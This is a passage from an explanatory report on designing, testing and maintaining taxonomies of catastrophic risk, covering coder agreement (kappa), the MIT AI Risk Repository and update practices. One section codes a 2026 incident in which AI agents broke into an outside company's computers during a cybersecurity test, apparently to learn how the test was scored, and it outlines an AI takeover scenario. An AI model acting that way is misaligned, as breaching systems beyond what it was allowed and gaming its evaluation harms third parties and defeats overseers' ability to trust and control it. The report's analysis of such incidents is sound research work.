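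The Act also narrowed the outcomes by defining existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so a permanent tyranny would not qualify. Tyranny might still count as a global catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of events that seriously harm civilisation or set it back, but RAND left it off its list.

Within these limits, the assessment is useful for planning research because it rates the strength of the evidence as well as the danger. Willis and colleagues found a geological record of large asteroid impacts but little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling on AI catastrophes. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80 per cent. For pandemics, they found strong evidence that natural outbreaks would become more common but little on laboratory accidents or engineered diseases, a difference that a funder would miss by treating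 pandemics as a single risk.

Willis and colleagues recommend making plans where the evidence is good enough and funding research to reduce the remaining uncertainty. This is sensible, but weak evidence alone does not make a hazard a research priority. For example, they know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so a more precise estimate of how often supereruptions happen might change very few decisions. In their summary, they call for a larger, coordinated federal research programme but do not rank the six hazards by research priority.

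### Whether maps have changed what people fund

There is little evidence that any risk map has changed funding or research. 80,000 Hours publishes its rankings to influence careers, and some people have probably followed them, but those people may already have shared its priorities. The suffering-risk centres chose their programmes partly for practical reasons, so their choices are not clear evidence of a map's influence either.

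The US Act led to an assessment and also required the government to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to its emergency plans. Congress imposed that requirement before RAND had assessed anything, so it did not result from the assessment. A new research programme with a budget that followed the assessment's findings would be a clearer sign of influence than the recommendation to create one, which shows only what its writers wanted.

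RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* used the list of six to study public opinion. This is weak evidence that maps improve priorities, because RAND also produced the list and may have reused it for convenience. But it suggests that an omission from one map can carry over into later research.

Funders may also find maps hard to use because they know little about what money can achieve. In a review of work on global catastrophic risks, the charity evaluator GiveWell said it had no strong understanding of how extra funding would reduce the risks, or of the track record of organisations in the field. Barrett found most surveys of catastrophic risk insightful but too qualitative to support firm recommendations about spending. He knew of only one study, from 2006, that had tried to compare measures quantitatively across many risks, and it left out some risks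 and some promising measures.

Secrecy makes influence harder to trace inside governments. An earlier RAND report gave the Department of Homeland Security a repeatable method for describing threats and hazards. RAND also wrote summaries of the threats to inform the department's priorities, but these are in a second volume that isn't public, so outsiders can't compare them with what the department later funded.

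## Testing a map and keeping it up to date

Before a funder bases its grants on a map, it should check that the categories work. A mapmaker can test whether the definitions are clear, whether scenarios from an unfamiliar source fit, whether the categories differ from one another, and whether sorting a scenario helps anyone decide what to do. The mapmaker can also check whether two people who sort the same scenarios separately get similar results. These tests are possible even for a map of human extinction, which has no past cases to compare it with.

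### Gundel's criteria

*Towards a New Typology of Crises* (Gundel, 2005) sets four conditions for a useful classification. The classes should be mutually exclusive, so that each crisis belongs to only one. They should be exhaustive, so that every crisis belongs somewhere, including those that have not happened yet. The classification should be relevant, meaning that similar prevention and response measures work for all the crises in a class. It should also be pragmatic, with few enough classes to manage and large enough differences between them to matter to people outside research.

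Gundel finds that the usual schemes fail at least one condition. Dividing crises into natural and man-made covers all of them, but many crises have both origins. A longer list with entries such as oil spills, terrorism and chemical explosions makes it easier to choose precautions, but a terrorist bomb at a chemical plant fits two entries. Either-or distinctions, such as national or international, are easy to apply but too general to help with a decision.

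A map of unprecedented events can have exclusive categories if the mapmaker tests one axis at a time and has a rule for overlaps. It can also be pragmatic, because anyone can count the categories.

A map of risks can be exhaustive only in the formal sense that a category called "other" gives every scenario a place. The mapmaker should therefore report how many scenarios end up there. Gundel compares classifying crises to shooting at a moving target, because future events may differ from past ones. For example, before the fire on a funicular railway at Kaprun in Austria, people knew that such a train could derail, but because it had no engine, they did not know it could burn down. The fire would have fit a category for transport accidents but not one for derailments. Broad categories therefore tend to last longer, although they give less guidance on precautions.

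Relevance is the hardest condition to meet. Gundel's own scheme sorts crises by whether people can predict them and whether they can influence them. In his scheme, people can influence a crisis only if they know of workable countermeasures, which they should have tested in practice. Nobody has tested a response to an AI takeover or a nuclear winter, so the scheme would fairly classify most of the small research funder's candidates as crises that people cannot influence, which wouldn't help the funder choose among them.

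A weaker condition is more realistic for a research map: the same experts and kinds of study should help with most scenarios in a category. The funder can check this by asking a few specialists to propose a project for each scenario without showing them the categories. If they propose completely different projects for two scenarios in one category, the category is probably too wide. If they propose the same projects for scenarios in two categories, the funder may not need both categories.

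### Whether two coders agree

A coder is someone who assigns scenarios to categories. Suppose two coders each sort 100 scenarios into accidents and misuse.

| | Coder B: accident | Coder B: misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: accident** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **Coder A: misuse** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 40 accidents and 30 cases of misuse, or 70 per cent of the scenarios. Some of this agreement could be due to chance. Coder A chooses "accident" 60 per cent of the time and coder B 50 per cent, so if they chose at random at those rates, they would both say "accident" for 30 per cent of scenarios (0.6 × 0.5) and both say "misuse" for 20 per cent (0.4 × 0.5). Chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement.

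Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got:

kappa = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a common scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", those up to 0.60 "moderate" and those up to 0.80 "substantial". Although these coders had 70 per cent agreement, their kappa is only at the top of the "fair" band.

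A low kappa doesn't identify the problem, so the mapmaker should read the 30 scenarios on which the coders disagreed. Perhaps many of them involve a scientist who deliberately breaks a safety rule but means no harm. If coder A calls this an accident and coder B calls it misuse, one more sentence in the definitions would settle it. Other scenarios might involve a thief who steals a virus and then drops it. This is both misuse and an accident, which no definition can change, so the map should allow two labels. If a scenario doesn't specify who released the virus, the coders need more information.

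Kappa can also be low because nearly all the scenarios belong to one category. Suppose two coders sort 100 scenarios. They both call 90 of them accidents but disagree on the other ten, with each coder calling a different five accidents. They agree 90 per cent of the time. But each calls 95 per cent of the scenarios accidents, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 per cent, and kappa is slightly below zero. The mapmaker should therefore publish the full table of the coders' classifications as well as the kappa. A high kappa doesn't show that the categories are useful, since two people could agree perfectly by sorting scenarios by their first letter.

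The group behind the MIT AI Risk Repository has tried a small test of this kind with its tracker, in which language models sort reports of AI incidents. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately rated ten incidents. The group measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between 1 and 4 as much worse than one between 2 and 3. Agreement was 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act and only 0.31 for the severity of harm.

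The figure for severity is worrying because the reviewers had the same documents and were rating events that had already happened. Experts who rate imagined catastrophes on a similar scale, as in the 2026 Delphi study, have less evidence to use. But ten incidents is a very small sample, and the group treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

The reviewers then settled their disagreements, and the group compared the labels from eight language models with the agreed ones. Four models did worse than chance on the EU risk level. After the group clarified its instructions, the best model matched the agreed labels on all five classifications at least as well as the two reviewers had matched each other. That model also gave the same answer in 94 per cent of repeated runs, although a model can repeat the same mistake.

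Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally tested whether outsiders can use the Repository's categories reliably. Only one person coded each entry. They did check agreement at an earlier stage, when two people judged which documents might be relevant and agreed on 21 of 23. But it's easier to agree that a paper classifies AI risks than to agree on which risk a paragraph describes.

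### Trying the map on new scenarios

A hold-out test checks a map against scenarios that were not used to build it. The group behind the incident tracker used the same ten incidents to improve its instructions and to measure the improvement, so the instructions may work better on those ten than on others. It now plans to keep a separate set of incidents for checking.

A mapmaker can test a risk map by setting one source aside before choosing the categories, then asking a coder to sort its scenarios. Suppose the source has 40 scenarios, of which 33 fit one category, five fit two categories and two fit none. The five that fit two categories suggest that some categories overlap too much, and the two that fit none show a gap in coverage. The coder must be free to answer "none", or forced choices will hide the gaps. A perfect score would still leave some doubt, because if 7 per cent of similar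 scenarios did not fit the map, a sample of 40 would contain no misfits about one time in twenty (0.93<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.05).

The Repository's growth is a rough test of this kind. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists four versions. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Risk Repository* (2024), an entry in an online directory, gives the number of subdomains in the first version. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, gives details of the third.

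| Version | Released | Source documents | Risk entries | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | About 770 | 23 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | Over 1,000 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 24 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 24 |

The team added more than 900 entries after the first version and needed only one new subdomain, for risks from several AIs interacting. This is a fairly good sign for coverage but isn't proof, because the team left about 13 per cent of all entries without a subdomain, either for lack of detail or because they did not fit its definition of a risk. The subdomain definitions also leave gaps, including one that a funder concerned with suffering would find serious. The second version added a framework on how AI could harm animals, but none of the 24 subdomains mentions animals, and the one for environmental harm is mainly about energy and materials.

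The team built the Repository's categories from published classifications, so real incidents test them in a different way. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has nearly 1,000 incidents classified under these categories: 283 under malicious actors, 261 under AI safety and failures, 219 under discrimination and toxic content, 109 under misinformation and 76 under privacy and security. That leaves at most about 40 for the other two domains, which include loss of human agency and competitive races. Those risks may still be important. News reports usually describe specific events, so they may miss a gradual loss of autonomy.

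### What should prompt an update

Slattery and colleagues found that few taxonomies of AI risk explain how to revise them. A mapmaker should decide this at the start, first by setting a date for the next review. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) recommends a review every three or six months for companies trying to build AI as capable as people. That interval makes sense for a technology that changes so quickly, but a map of volcanic risks could go a year or more between reviews.

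The mapmaker should change the map before the next review if a scenario fits no category, coders keep disagreeing about the same definition, or new evidence could affect a grant that the funder is about to make. To notice such evidence, the mapmaker needs a regular supply of new material.

One source of updates for a map is a living bibliography, a list of publications that its maintainers keep adding to. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge started one for its field, the Existential Risk Research Assessment, for which volunteers and a machine-learning program screen abstracts.

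The maintainers of a bibliography need a rule for when to stop screening papers. Slattery and colleagues planned to continue until they had found all their key papers, screened more than a tenth of the records and at least twice the number they expected to be relevant, and seen 50 irrelevant records in a row. Maintainers could use similar rules for each new batch of records. They can use the bibliography to find new studies that contradict old estimates, but a rise in the number of papers about a risk may only mean that the subject has become fashionable.

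Horizon scans are another source of new material. Their results should go on a watch list first, because an issue can sound plausible at a workshop before there is evidence of a risk. Each entry needs a date and a note of what evidence would move it to the main map. For a new method of making viruses, that evidence might be a successful experiment by a second laboratory.

The mapmaker should also review every issue on each old watch list, including those that came to nothing, to calculate what share became important, a figure the conservation scans lack. Knowing that three of 20 issues had become important after five years, for example, would help the funder decide how much attention to give the next list.

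### Who decides, and how to record it

Anyone can suggest a document to the MIT project. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024), at least one reviewer screens each suggestion, one person then extracts and codes the risks, and the core team discusses unclear cases. The team publishes a record of what it included and rejected. It accepted 22 of 44 suggestions up to March 2025, but only nine of 78 from then until December. Outsiders can use this record to check whether the later suggestions were less relevant or the reviewers had become stricter.

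A small funder could let one editor add scenarios alone, because each affects one entry, but require a second person to approve any change to the categories, because a new category can change the totals for several others. The second person should also repeat the coder test on the scenarios that moved. Each version needs a number, a date and a list of changes with reasons, and old versions should stay available.

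New categories can make trends misleading. Suppose a map has 40 scenarios under "AI failures" in 2026. By 2027 the mapmaker has added ten more and moved 15 of the 50 to a new category for interacting AI systems. The old category now has 35 scenarios, so it seems to have shrunk, although nothing has left the map. The mapmaker should re-sort the 2026 scenarios by the new definitions. If 12 of the 40 belong in the new category, the correct comparison is a rise from 28 to 35 in the old category and from 12 to 15 in the new one. These counts still only measure how many scenarios people have described, so the rise doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous.

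Each category also needs a permanent name or code. On the Repository's main web page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 4.2 is fraud and 4.3 is cyberattacks and weapons. In Slattery and colleagues' paper, the numbers are the other way round. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*, the share of incidents under "4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Anyone who looked up 4.3 on the main web page would conclude that the rise was in cyberattacks and weapons.

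### Coding an incident from 2026

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into an outside company's computers during a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and thought the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored. The table shows how a coder might classify the incident with the Repository's categories.

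| Axis | Likely code | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | People designed the test and did not isolate the agents well enough |
| Intent | Intentional | The break-in served the agents' goal, but the developer did not intend it |
| Timing | Before deployment, if the developer had not yet released the model | Developers often release, monitor and retrain a model in repeated cycles |
| Subdomain | AI pursuing its own goals | Dangerous capabilities and interacting AIs also fit |

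The cyberattack subdomain fits less well than its name suggests, because it covers people who use AI as a weapon. The axes also depend on one another. A coder who blames the people who ran the test would change the entity to "human" and then have to change the intent to "unintentional". So two reasonable coders could disagree on three of the four rows.

Some of this doubt may never go away. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable and recommends ways to allow for it, including when the causes or extent of harm are unclear. A simple precaution is to let coders enter "unknown" and update it later.

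The incident could also change how the funder grades its evidence. Suppose the funder uses four grades: argument only, laboratory tests, a real case on a small scale, and a real catastrophe. In its scenario for an AI takeover, AI systems act against their developers' wishes, attack outside computers, gain lasting power and prevent people from regaining control. The incident raises the grade for attacking outside computers to "a real case on a small scale". It doesn't change the grades for gaining lasting power or preventing people from regaining control, so the funder should grade each step separately.

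How much a better grade for the evidence should raise a probability estimate depends on the earlier estimate. Someone who already expected such break-ins has little reason to change theirs, while someone who thought them impossible should raise it a lot. The incident also makes it less urgent for research to show that such attacks can happen, and more useful to study how people could stop one early.

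Counting incidents is a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson warns that most harm from AI goes unreported, and lists how to distinguish incidents, hazards and near misses as an open question. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives a practical rule for separating incidents from hazards. If two of three articles about an event describe a hazard, the monitor labels the event a hazard. This rule is easy to apply, but news articles often repeat one another, so the majority may share one original source.

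### Using a second taxonomy

Koessler and Schuett advise companies to keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risk, because any single one will probably miss some risks. They also show how a scheme made for one purpose can expose a gap in another. Avin and colleagues' 2018 table included AI only as a weapon. By combining the table's categories differently, Koessler and Schuett found a scenario in which people trust machines too much and come to depend completely on AI systems for food, and the food supply then breaks down.

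The small research funder could sort its scenarios twice, once with Avin and colleagues' framework and once with Baumann's classes of suffering risk. The suffering of artificial minds has an obvious place in Baumann's typology but hardly fits the framework. A natural pandemic hardly fits the typology, but the framework has an obvious place for it. If a scenario fits neither, the funder should look for a third scheme or write a new category.

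Building a taxonomy takes a lot of time. Koessler and Schuett point out that the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind has 23 authors. A small funder should therefore borrow published schemes, but check where they came from. For example, the MIT team developed its domains from Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, so the two are likely to omit some of the same risks.

### When nobody maintains a map

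Even well-supported maps fall behind schedule. The MIT AI Risk Initiative planned to publish quarterly updates in 2025 but released two that year. In August 2026, its website still listed the December 2025 version as the latest, although the team now aims to review new documents twice a year.

Copies and summaries go out of date sooner. In 2026, the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* still described the Repository as having 23 subdomains, more than a year after the team added another. Contributors to the database are responsible for their own taxonomies, so its editors may not see updating the description as their job. The MIT team's own announcement of version 4 is also inconsistent. It gives the new total of over 1,700 risks near the top, but the old figures of 65 sources and 1,600 risks further down.

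An old map can do more harm than an obviously incomplete one, because readers can't tell which entries somebody has checked recently. The Center on Long-Term Risk sensibly marked its ranked list of research questions as out of date. A mapmaker can also put the date of the last check next to each scenario, so readers can judge a pandemic entry from 2019 differently from one written after COVID-19.

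The funder should budget for this work. Checking 60 scenarios twice a year, at an hour each, takes 120 hours, or about three working weeks. If that is too much, the funder could check only the scenarios that affect its next grant and label the rest as an archive. Slattery and colleagues have promised to say so on the Repository's website if the Repository becomes an archive.
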